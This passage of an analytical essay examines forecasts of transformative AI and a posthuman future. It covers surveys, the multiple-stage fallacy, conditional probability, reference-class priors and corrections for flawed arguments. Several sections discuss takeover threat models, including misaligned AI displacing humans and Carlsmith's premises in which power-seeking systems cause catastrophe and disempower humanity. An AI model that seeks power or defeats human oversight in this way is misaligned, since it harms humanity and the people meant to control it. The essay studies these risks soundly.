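None of these figures is the probability of a superintelligence by 2043. A system that far outthought everybody but cost $10,000 an hour, or had no robots to work with, would fail Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's test for transformative AGI, but it could still be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. They accept that superhuman AGI might arrive before it is affordable, and they expect the chance of transformative AGI to be substantially higher after 2043.

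### Karnofsky's estimates

In 2021, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, estimated when AI systems could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he gave such systems a more than 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two in three by 2100.

If such systems arrive, he thought there was at least a 50 percent chance that humans "as we know them" would soon stop being the main force in world events. Digital people, misaligned AI or something else would take over that role. And if that happened, he saw at least a 50 percent chance that whoever or whatever was in charge would be able to create a stable civilization across the galaxy, lasting for billions of years. Together these imply

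2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 for a world that humans no longer run, and

1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 for one that could also found the galactic civilization.

Both results are minimums, because Karnofsky said "at least" each time. He also put the chance that this is the most important century, "in one sense or another", at 15 to 30 percent, slightly below the one-sixth and one-third that follow from his own figures.

A straight line between his estimates for 2036 and 2060 gives roughly 20 percent by 2043, about fifty times the figure from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. Part of the gap exists because his forecast is about AI that automates research, while theirs is about AI that can do nearly every job for less than $25 an hour, which is a stricter requirement.

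Karnofsky's one-third comes closer than most estimates to a probability for a posthuman future, but it covers a somewhat different set of outcomes. It includes worlds run by digital people, which would probably pass several of Bostrom's thresholds, and worlds run by misaligned machines, which might not if the machines were not persons. It leaves out posthuman futures in which people stay in charge, such as one where AI cures ageing and otherwise does as they ask.

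### Recent surveys and forecasts

Forecasters have mostly moved their dates for AGI earlier since 2021. By early 2026, central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing trends fell in the 2030s, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field.

The last large survey of AI researchers found that, as a group, they expected it later. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and published the results in a journal two years later. More recent opinions come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's April–May 2026 round. The newest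 forecast in the table is the AI Futures Project's, published on 10 November.

| Source | Event | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Science continues without major disruption | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | Machines can fully automate every occupation | None | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
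| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most LEAP panellists agree that AGI exists | None | 80% before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI has had an impact comparable to the rise of humans | None | 11% by 2040 |
| Lifland and colleagues | An AI company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
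| Lifland and colleagues | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | Presumably the same | 35–65% before 2028 |

The dates in the first two rows are 69 years apart, although they describe almost the same event. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ so much. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue undisturbed, and the question about occupations followed questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

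The answers also depended on how the survey asked for dates. Researchers asked to name a year for a given probability put the 50 percent point for all tasks 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Estimates that vary this much with the wording can't be very precise. They are also more than three years old, and the 50 percent date for all tasks had moved from 2060 to 2047 in the year before the survey.

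LEAP's definition of AGI is easier to meet in some ways. It covers only non-physical work, and the system may cost up to five times as much as a person. It has to be commercially available and beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. The median expert expects this by 2050, but only on the assumption that it happens before 2100. Multiplying by the 80 percent chance that it does gives roughly

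- 20 percent by 2039
- 40 percent by 2050
- 60 percent by 2065.

The probability therefore reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s, not in 2050. This date is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. The superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

The AI Futures Project's recent forecast is far more aggressive. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their timelines had barely changed. In November they extrapolated several trends, including how much AI speeds up researchers' work and how much of that work Anthropic has automated. They got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028 for AI researchers that outperform the best human team. The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods use METR's assessment of Anthropic, which was also the largest single reason they moved their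 dates.

Their condition also matters because, in the same article, they urge AI companies to pause or slow down. The middle of their range for AI that beats top experts before 2028 is 50 percent. Someone who accepts that figure, but sees a 20 percent chance of a substantial slowdown and thinks it would rule out such AI by then, should put the overall probability at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent.

Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, likewise reports experts as saying that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. This gives no probability, and experts could say it while thinking that superintelligence will more likely arrive decades later, or never. In an earlier survey, volunteers' median forecast for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters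 predict 2025 AI progress* describes that survey as a way to track something like the worldview of "AI 2027", a scenario of very rapid progress, so it may have attracted people who already took early dates seriously. But recent progress gives early dates some support. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that progress over the previous eighteen months was faster than most forecasters had expected.

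### From a capability to a posthuman future

Almost all these forecasts are about what AI will be able to do. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption." A forecast that machines will be able to do every task could therefore come true while most people still live about eighty years, work in ordinary jobs and have ordinary minds.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that LEAP's forecasters associated rapid AI progress with a gain of about ten years in life expectancy. That would be a huge achievement for medicine, but Bostrom's threshold is 500 years, which requires a death rate of about one in 500 a year at every age. Someone can therefore consistently expect AGI soon and a posthuman condition much later.

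To get from a forecast of human-level AI to the probability of a posthuman future, a forecaster needs at least three more estimates. The first is the chance that human-level AI leads to superintelligence or other technology powerful enough to change the human condition. The second is the chance that civilization survives this and uses the technology widely enough to pass the posthuman threshold. The third is the chance that a posthuman future arrives by some other route.

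Grace and colleagues asked about the first of these. The median researcher gave a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of machines being able to do every task, and a 60 percent chance within thirty years. The median chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically was 20 percent within two years and 80 percent within thirty.

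For a rough total, take the LEAP experts' 80 percent for AGI before 2100 and the researchers' 60 percent for vastly superhuman AI within thirty years. Nobody has surveyed experts on the remaining step, so the invented percentages from the earlier comparison of outcomes have to stand in for it. If a posthuman future must include humans or their descendants, the total is

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.29.

The estimate rises to 36 percent if machine successors also count, and to 46 percent if the lasting presence of a superintelligence is enough. With no deadline, all three estimates are too low even on these assumptions, because superintelligence might take longer than thirty years, AGI might arrive after 2100, and medicine might produce posthumans without either.

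Combining different people's answers in this way is risky. For example, the middle of the AI Futures Project's range and the researchers' 10 percent for the first two years together imply only a 5 percent chance of vastly superhuman AI by 2030. But probably very few people believe both numbers, because those who expect AI to overtake top experts by 2028 mostly expect it to keep improving very quickly after that.

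The question about the rise of humans avoids some of this, because LEAP's panellists judged AI's overall impact directly. They used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver that puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts gave level 10 an 11 percent chance by 2040, level 9 a 24 percent chance and level 8 a 35 percent chance. Superforecasters gave level 10 about 8.5 percent.

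An impact as large as the rise of humans would very probably satisfy the last, open-ended criterion on Bostrom's list. The experts gave such an impact 11 percent, about half of the roughly 20 percent that their other answers imply for AGI by 2039. That ratio resembles Karnofsky's even odds that humans would lose their central role once transformative AI arrived. But the experts could have given some of the 11 percent to worlds without AGI as LEAP defines it, and a change that large could also end in human extinction.

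## Is it sound to multiply the conditions together?

An estimate such as 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.29 for a posthuman future relies on the product rule, as do the calculations by Nielsen and by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. The rule holds whether or not the events influence each other, as long as each factor is conditional on the steps before it. The estimate can still be wrong, because people often misjudge the inputs or include steps that the outcome doesn't require.

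### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages Trump would have to get through and gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each, which multiplies to 1/64, or 1.6 percent. Trump won the nomination. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used this forecast to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone splits an event into stages, multiplies badly judged probabilities and gets a number far too small.

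Yudkowsky thinks the main error is using unconditional probabilities. The estimate for stage five should assume that Trump has already survived stages one to four, and anyone who saw him do that would have concluded that he was a stronger candidate than they had thought. By late March 2016 he had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74 percent. The comparison is slightly unfair to Silver, because traders in March also knew how well Trump had done at each stage. Yudkowsky adds that knowing the rule may not be enough, since people change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when it happens.

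A chain of stages can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Yudkowsky doubts that this mattered much in Silver's case, but the article *multiple stage fallacy* notes that Trump won enough delegates to avoid the convention fight that Silver had expected at the sixth stage.

The remaining error is that people avoid probabilities near zero or one. This makes the product of a long chain too low when most of its steps are really close to certain. Someone who never goes above 0.8 for a single step can't get more than 11 percent out of ten steps, however likely the event is. The same habit can make a product too high when a step is very unlikely. If the true chance of a step is one in a million and people say 1 percent, the result is ten thousand times too large. According to a comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, members of the public gave estimates of extinction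 risk that were six orders of magnitude lower when researchers asked for odds instead of percentages.

The Advocate reported that Silver later admitted his early figures were "subjective odds" and did not come from a statistical model. According to a passage quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), he thought 10 or 15 percent would have been reasonable. Fairly small changes to his stage estimates would have produced that total. If the fifth stage is roughly 90 percent and the sixth roughly 80 percent, as Yudkowsky reads the market price, the first four need only 61 to 68 percent each, instead of 50, to give a total of 10 to 15 percent.

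### Steps that share a cause

Suppose a project has five steps, and the world is equally likely to be "easy" or "hard". In an easy world each step has a 0.9 chance of success, and in a hard world 0.3. The average for every step is 0.6, and multiplying the averages gives 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. But all five steps take place in the same world, so the true probability is

(0.5 × 0.9⁵) + (0.5 × 0.3⁵) = 0.295 + 0.001 ≈ 0.30.

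The product rule gives the same 30 percent if every input is conditional. Each success is evidence that the world is easy, which raises the chance of the next one:

| Step | Chance that the world is easy, after the earlier successes | Chance that this step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% |
| 4 | 96% | 88% |
| 5 | 99% | 89% |

A forecaster therefore has to enter 89 percent for the fifth step, even though its overall chance of success is only 60 percent. This is hard by intuition, particularly for someone who thinks the first four steps will probably fail.

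The steps towards a posthuman future probably share causes too. If new ideas only slowly become harder to find, people are more likely to build human-level AI, that AI is more likely to improve itself, and medicine is more likely to control ageing. Nielsen's lowest reasonable estimates were 0.1 for human-level computers within a century and 0.1 for rapid self-improvement after that. The formula is correct, but anyone who gave human-level computers a probability of 0.1 and then saw them arrive would have to conclude that progress in AI was much easier than they had thought. They could keep 0.1 for rapid self-improvement only if they had a separate reason to doubt it.

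Dependence can also make the product too high. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect progress towards AGI to make war and regulation more likely. Suppose rapid progress has a 50 percent chance and leads to war 40 percent of the time, while slow progress never does. The overall chance of avoiding war is 80 percent, and multiplying 0.5 by 0.8 gives 0.4 for rapid progress without war. The true figure is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, because the chance of avoiding war is only 60 percent if progress is rapid.

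### Defences of splitting

Yudkowsky says he has never used this style of reasoning and recommends that nobody else use it. Among his examples, he most harshly criticized the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work. In his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman points out that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps going well. He had considered other routes, such as reviving the frozen body itself, which he gave less than a 0.1 percent chance. He had also wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if his estimate had been high enough.

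Kaufman concedes that it is hard to imagine several surprises and fully absorb their implications. A comment on Yudkowsky's post gives an example. By Kaufman's figures, preservation had only about a 3 percent chance of going well. If it did go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make many of the later steps easier.

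Kaufman's evidence that the method works in general comes from business. Companies estimate how many people will become customers by multiplying together the shares of people who get through each step of the process, and he says this is much more accurate than guessing the final share directly. But a company can count how many of the people who reached one step went on to the next, so it can measure each conditional probability. Nobody has such data for the steps from human-level AI to a posthuman future.

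Joe Carlsmith offers another defence, which is that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things it assumes. Someone could give "AI will soon transform civilization" a probability of 80 percent without noticing that it requires machines to match people, then surpass them, and then change how everyone lives. In a separate work, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith divided an argument that AI will cause a catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability. The report acknowledges that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so that adding premises lowers the result. It also treats the result as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false.

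A more recent dispute shows that two people can agree on the rules and still disagree about whether somebody has followed them. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by misaligned AI at 2.6 percent. He gave a 90 percent chance that people will build superintelligent agents, 30 percent that ordinary training fails to make them safe, 30 percent that better methods fail too, 40 percent that people don't shut the systems down after a near miss, and 80 percent that the systems are then able to defeat humanity:

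0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026.

The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said he had conditioned each estimate on the earlier ones. Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answers that saying so doesn't make it true, and that the list omits other routes to disaster, such as people misusing an AI that obeys them. (The blogger had estimated misuse separately, at 8 percent.) Harms has a point about the conditioning, because the failure of ordinary training would suggest that making AI safe is hard and that better methods might fail too. Raising the chance that better methods fail to 50 percent, and the chance that nobody shuts the systems down to 60 percent, gives about 6.5 percent. That is two and a half times the original figure, but still far below the estimates of people who consider disaster likely.

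### Steps that may not be necessary

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate the probability of transformative AGI by 2043 by multiplying the probabilities of ten steps. They admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but say that they allowed for different routes to AGI and estimated each step on the condition that the earlier ones had succeeded. They made the steps generic enough to cover many kinds of AGI, and they assumed that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's world does.

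They challenge readers to get above 10 percent with their own numbers. With ten steps, that requires an average probability of at least 79 percent per step, whereas the average in their estimate is 58 percent (these are geometric means, the appropriate average for numbers that are multiplied). The challenge is therefore hard partly because there are ten steps.

Critics objected that many of the steps only make AGI easier or harder. Very efficient algorithms could make up for expensive chips, and very capable AI could manage with mediocre robots. Multiplying the probabilities of such steps can give far too low an answer. For example, the sum of five independent quantities, each distributed symmetrically around its average, has a 50 percent chance of being above average. Requiring all five to be above average would wrongly put that chance at 1/32, or about 3 percent, because the sum can be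 above average even when some of the quantities are not. Using conditional probabilities doesn't fix the error, because the quantities are independent and each probability stays at 50 percent.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that "derailment" means an event that delays AGI beyond 2043, which most wars and pandemics would not do. This makes avoiding derailment necessary by definition, but how likely that is depends on how early everything else is ready. If AGI were otherwise on course for 2032, a war that delayed it by five years wouldn't count as derailment. They accept that their probabilities of derailment are high partly because they expect AGI, if it comes at all, to come near the deadline. Anyone more optimistic about algorithms and costs should therefore also think wars and depressions less likely to derail AGI. Treating the first three steps as certain and leaving the rest unchanged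 gives about 10 percent, but the result should be higher than that.

### Too many routes

Listing many alternative routes can inflate a probability, just as listing many necessary steps can shrink it. If there are ten independent routes to a posthuman future and each has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. If each route's true chance is 1 percent, the total is just under 10 percent. Few people have a strong sense of the difference between 1 and 10 percent for something like mind uploading, but in this example that difference determines whether a posthuman future is likely.

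The same arithmetic applies when the chances are split by year instead of by route. Harms imagines someone who gives humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each year of the coming century, because 99 percent feels reasonable for a year like 2093. This implies a 63 percent chance of doom within the century. Casually assigning a 1 percent chance per year to reaching a posthuman condition would likewise imply a 63 percent chance of reaching it within the century.

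Shared causes also matter for routes, but with the opposite effect. In the earlier example of four routes with independent even chances of being blocked, the chance that at least one is open is 94 percent. Suppose instead that a single obstacle has a 40 percent chance of blocking all four, and that otherwise each route has an independent one-in-six chance of being blocked. Each route still has a 50 percent chance of being blocked, since 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5, but the chance that at least one is open falls to 60 percent. Such an obstacle would greatly weaken Bostrom's case against a permanent plateau.

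### The mean and the median

People are also uncertain about the probabilities they multiply. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by Bates, argues that this uncertainty makes the risk of an AI catastrophe much lower than most forecasters think. Bates surveyed 42 people with an interest in AI risk about six steps similar to Carlsmith's, assuming that AGI is invented. Their average answers multiply to 18.7 percent. Bates then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6 percent, and about half were below 3 percent.

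Low answers have this effect because high ones can't cancel them. If one condition has a probability of 10 percent, the product can't exceed 10 percent, even if every other condition is certain. Many of the simulated products were therefore tiny, but about one in 20 was 50 percent or higher, and these few large values pull the ordinary mean up to perhaps 15 percent.

When the probability of each step is uncertain, the law of total probability makes the chance of the event the ordinary mean of the possible products. Suppose there are two steps, each equally likely to have a true probability of 0.9 or 0.1, independently of the other. The product is then equally likely to be 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 or 0.01. The median and the geometric mean are both 0.09, but the ordinary mean is 0.25. In a hundred unrelated cases like this, about 25 of the events would happen, so someone who bet against them at odds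 based on 9 percent would lose money.

Bates took the method from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why people see no alien civilizations. The mean can mislead in that case because it is an average number of civilizations, while the question is how probable it is that there are none. If a coin toss decided whether the galaxy would contain ten billion civilizations or none, the average would be five billion, but there would be a 50% chance that the galaxy was empty. Bates's simulations already produce probabilities, so averaging them gives the answer.

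Anyone estimating how likely a posthuman future is needs the mean. The median instead indicates what the risk would probably turn out to be if people learned the true value of each factor, which is useful for planning. Bates recommends preparing separately for a low-risk world and a high-risk one, and finding out which we live in. That makes sense whatever the mean is.

The simulations also combine one person's answer to the first question with another person's answer to the second. Bates acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle" if the factors are correlated, and they may well be. Reviewers of Carlsmith's report who gave one premise a high probability tended to give the others high probabilities too, and 13 of the 15 correlations between pairs of premises were positive. This is weak evidence because there were only about a dozen reviewers. But if the factors are positively correlated,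 the true mean is higher than the product of the averages, as in the example of the easy and hard worlds.

### Does splitting a question improve the answer?

Experiments suggest that people overestimate the probability of a chain of events when they judge it as a whole. In 1973 the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel let people choose between bets. The first won if they drew a red marble from a bag that was half red. The second won if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red, replacing the marble each time. Most preferred the second, although it wins only 48 percent of the time. They also preferred the first bet to one that won if at least one of seven draws was red from a bag that was 10 percent red, although that bet wins 52 percent of the time. People therefore seem to base their estimates on the probability of each event, so they overestimate the chance that all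 of them happen and underestimate the chance that at least one does. Multiplying corrects both mistakes when the probabilities of the individual events are known, as they were in these bets.

Splitting an event into parts can also distort people's judgments of its probability. In their 1994 support theory, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people judge how probable a description is by how much evidence it brings to mind. A more detailed description brings more to mind, so the parts of an event can together seem more probable than the whole. In one of their experiments, students estimated, on average, a 58 percent chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes. Other students gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, and these added up to 73 percent. Listing the routes to a posthuman future could inflate its estimated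 probability in the same way, and listing the ways development could fail could make failure seem more likely.

Splitting an estimate into parts seems to help most when people have little idea of the answer. In 1994 Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong had 280 people estimate quantities either directly or by multiplying component estimates. Multiplying improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and very uncertain, but often reduced it otherwise. A posthuman future is uncertain too, but the quantities in the study had known answers, and an error in a probability can't be as large as an error in a number that might be in the billions.

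A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting competition, recalled in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post that the best forecasters there split questions into parts all the time. This is one person's recollection, not a controlled comparison.

Respondents to Bates's survey estimated the overall risk directly, as well as the probability of each of the six steps. Their direct estimates averaged 23.2 percent, compared with 18.7 percent from multiplying the averages for the steps. For the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1 and 29.6 percent. The direct estimates were a little higher, as one would expect if splitting a risk into steps lowers estimates. We can't tell from the survey which method was more accurate, since nobody knows the true risk.

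### A test with Carlsmith's premises

Superforecasters recruited by the company Good Judgment also gave probabilities for Carlsmith's premises. In September 2022, 21 of them answered separately. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where others joined them, and gave final answers in May 2023. Each probability covers the period up to 2070 and assumes that the earlier premises are true. The table gives the median for each group.

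| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans strategically and outperforms the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Versions that don't seek power are much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
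| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| *Product of the figures above* | 5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| *Overall estimate* | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The overall estimate was five times the product of the medians in 2023, but only a third of the product in 2022. The 2023 gap looks like the multiple-stage fallacy, but neither gap shows that any individual was inconsistent, because multiplying medians doesn't give the median of the products. If three people each give 1 percent to a different one of three premises and 90 percent to the other two, each person's overall estimate is the product of their own numbers, 0.8 percent. Yet the median for every premise is 90 percent, and the medians multiply to 73 percent.

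A fair test compares each person's overall estimate with the product of that person's own figures. Most of the superforecasters' overall estimates in 2022 match their products, which suggests that they multiplied and didn't judge the whole separately. One exception gave 15 percent overall, although that person's figures multiply to 0.4 percent. Among the earlier reviewers, Lifland's figures multiply to 30 percent, the same as his overall estimate. Kokotajlo's multiply to 44 percent, but his overall estimate was 65 percent. Both figures can be right if a catastrophe could also happen in ways that the premises don't cover.

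Carlsmith later raised his own overall estimate from 5 percent to more than 10 percent. The superforecasters were more confident than he had originally been in each of the first three premises, but their overall estimate was still much lower, mainly because they doubted that AI would do enormous damage and then permanently defeat humanity. Estimating each premise separately makes the source of this disagreement visible, which direct estimates of 1 percent and 10 percent would not have done.

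## Can a probability for an unprecedented event be justified?

Anyone who splits the path to a posthuman future into steps still has to give each step a probability. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident by counting past accidents, but civilization has never become posthuman, so an estimate such as 29 percent needs some other justification.

### Credences and frequencies

A probability can be a frequency, such as the share of drivers who have an accident each year. It can also be a physical tendency, such as a radioactive atom's tendency to decay within the hour, or a credence, which is a degree of belief. Civilization on Earth will become posthuman or it won't, so the frequency in our single case will be either 0 or 100 percent. There may be a physical tendency towards such a future, but nobody knows how to measure it. The 29 percent can therefore only be a credence.

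Some credences are still better than others. A person's credences should be consistent with each other and change by the right amount when new evidence arrives. Over many questions they should also be well calibrated, meaning that events the person calls 20 percent likely happen about 20 percent of the time. Forecasting contests often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

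One event can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, but it can favour one forecaster over another. The reasonable people Nielsen describes put the probability of a post-human era within a century at between 0.2 and 73 percent. If the era arrives in that time, the outcome favours the highest forecast over the lowest by about 365 to 1. If it doesn't, the outcome favours the lowest over the highest by less than 4 to 1.

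Scott Alexander's blog post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues that percentages only make ordinary statements about likelihood more exact. Everyone accepts statements like "people probably won't land on Mars before 2050", but "probably won't" covers both a 5 percent and a 25 percent chance, and a space agency might plan differently for each. The post adds that when the best forecasters say 17 percent, the event happens about 17 percent of the time, so an oil trader would do better using their numbers than random ones. This shows that probabilities for one-off events can be useful. But those forecasters practiced on thousands of questions about elections and wars that were settled within months, and nobody has had such practice with posthuman futures.

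Alexander also says that someone who knows nothing about a yes-or-no question should answer 50 percent. But ignorance alone doesn't determine a starting probability, because the answer depends on how the person divides up the possibilities. If the options are "posthuman" and "not posthuman", each gets 50 percent. If they are Bostrom's four families (extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity), a posthuman future gets 25 percent.

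### Laplace's rule and reference classes

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the probability of an event from a run of past successes and failures. He imagined someone who knew only that the sun had risen every day so far and wanted the probability that it would rise tomorrow. The rule assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. After *n* failures and no successes, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

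1 / (n + 2).

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to AGI, meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human for no more money. The field began in 1956, so by the end of 2020 it had failed for 64 years, and the chance of success in the next year was 1/66. The chance of failing for sixteen more years was

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80,

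which leaves a 20 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

Davidson doesn't believe this figure, because the same rule would have given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91 percent chance within the first ten. Counting months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99 percent, although nothing about the research has changed.

His remedy is to replace Laplace's 50 percent with a more sensible chance of success in the first year, 1/N. In the simplest version, after *n* years of failure, the chance of success within the next *m* years is

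m / (N + n + m − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. To choose N, Davidson looks at reference classes, which are groups of similar past cases. He calls the results "semi-informative priors" because they use a little general knowledge but ignore how close researchers seem to be to AGI. They represent what someone isolated since 1956 might reasonably have believed in 2021 after hearing only how much research people had done and that AGI hadn't arrived.

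The table applies the formula from the end of 2020.

| Reference class | First-year chance | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Laplace's rule) | 1/2 | 20% | 55% |
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, optimistic reading | 1/50 | 12% | 41% |
| The same, conservative reading | 1/300 | 4.2% | 18% |
| The same, lower bound | 1/3000 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
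| Technologies that transform work and society, upper bound | 1/130 | 7.7% | 29% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 6.4% | 26% |

An estimate depends on both the reference class and how one interprets it. Davidson considers ambitious technologies the most informative class, yet its figures for 2036 range from 0.5 to 12 percent. He lists eleven successes, with a median completion time of 75 years, and warns that such a list leaves out fields that failed. He also finds that applying the method to every revolutionary technology under development, with a high enough first-year chance for each, would predict more revolutions per decade than anyone should expect.

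The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. Davidson's central estimate for 2036 is 4 percent if each trial is a year. It rises to 8 percent if he counts researchers' working years, and to 15 percent if he counts increases in computing power, because both were growing fast. He weights these versions by intuition and arrives at about 8 percent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent.

With a first-year chance of 1/300, the simple formula lowers the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 percent to 10/379, or 2.6 percent, after six more years without AGI, ending in 2026. This drop is odd because in those same six years AI went from writing passable paragraphs to helping prove the Riemann hypothesis. A prior of this kind is only a starting point, since the evidence it leaves out can matter far more than what it includes.

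The problem is worse for a posthuman condition. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years without reaching one. If each of those years counts as a failed trial, Laplace's rule gives a posthuman condition a 0.05 percent chance of arriving in the next century. If the count starts with the Industrial Revolution, around 1760, the chance is 27 percent, more than 500 times as high. Davidson faces a similar choice when he considers that people may have been trying to automate work since 5000 BC. He gives less weight to years with little technological progress, which on one measure shrinks the seven millennia before 1956 to 139 trials. That is sensible, but it uses a theory about what drives change, so the answer no longer comes from counting alone. (Some philosophers start instead from humanity's position in history, which is just as controversial.)

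### Correcting for faulty arguments

Most estimates rely on an argument or a model as well as a prior. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an estimate is only the probability of the event *if the argument is sound*. Let X be the event and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Suppose an argument gives a posthuman future a probability of 95 percent. Someone thinks that the argument has a 70 percent chance of being sound and would otherwise put the probability at 20 percent. That person's credence should be

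(0.95 × 0.7) + (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.665 + 0.06 = 0.725,

or 72.5 percent. The last term is there because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

Ord and his co-authors were mainly interested in tiny risks, such as the risk that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. Suppose a report puts such a risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

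The correction is large for extreme estimates and small for moderate ones. With the same 70 percent and 20 percent, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of 0.4 percent for transformative AGI by 2043 rises to about 6 percent, while an estimate of 29 percent falls only to 26 percent. A forecaster who reports 99 percent or 0.1 percent is therefore claiming great confidence in the argument as well as in its inputs.

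Ord and colleagues judge whether an argument is sound by dividing it into theory, model and calculation. In a forecast of an intelligence explosion, the theory might be that research produces growth, the model a formula linking software quality to past research, and the calculation the arithmetic. If the theory has a 90 percent chance of being adequate, the model an 80 percent chance given the theory, and the arithmetic a 97 percent chance of being correct, the argument has about a 70 percent chance of being sound. Allowing a 3 percent chance of an arithmetic error may not be too cautious, since about 11 percent of the statistical results in one sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors.

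A second argument helps if its flaws are independent of the first one's. If two such arguments each have a 70 percent chance of being sound, there is only a 9 percent chance that both are unsound. If one sound argument is enough to justify a credence of 95 percent, the credence in the example rises from 72.5 to about 88 percent. But arguments for a posthuman future often share premises. Two growth models that both assume AI can replace human researchers will both be wrong if it can't.

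Even after the correction, the estimate depends on judgement. Somebody has to supply the 70 percent, and the 20 percent is a prior with all the problems of reference classes.

### Are the estimates too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters have three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

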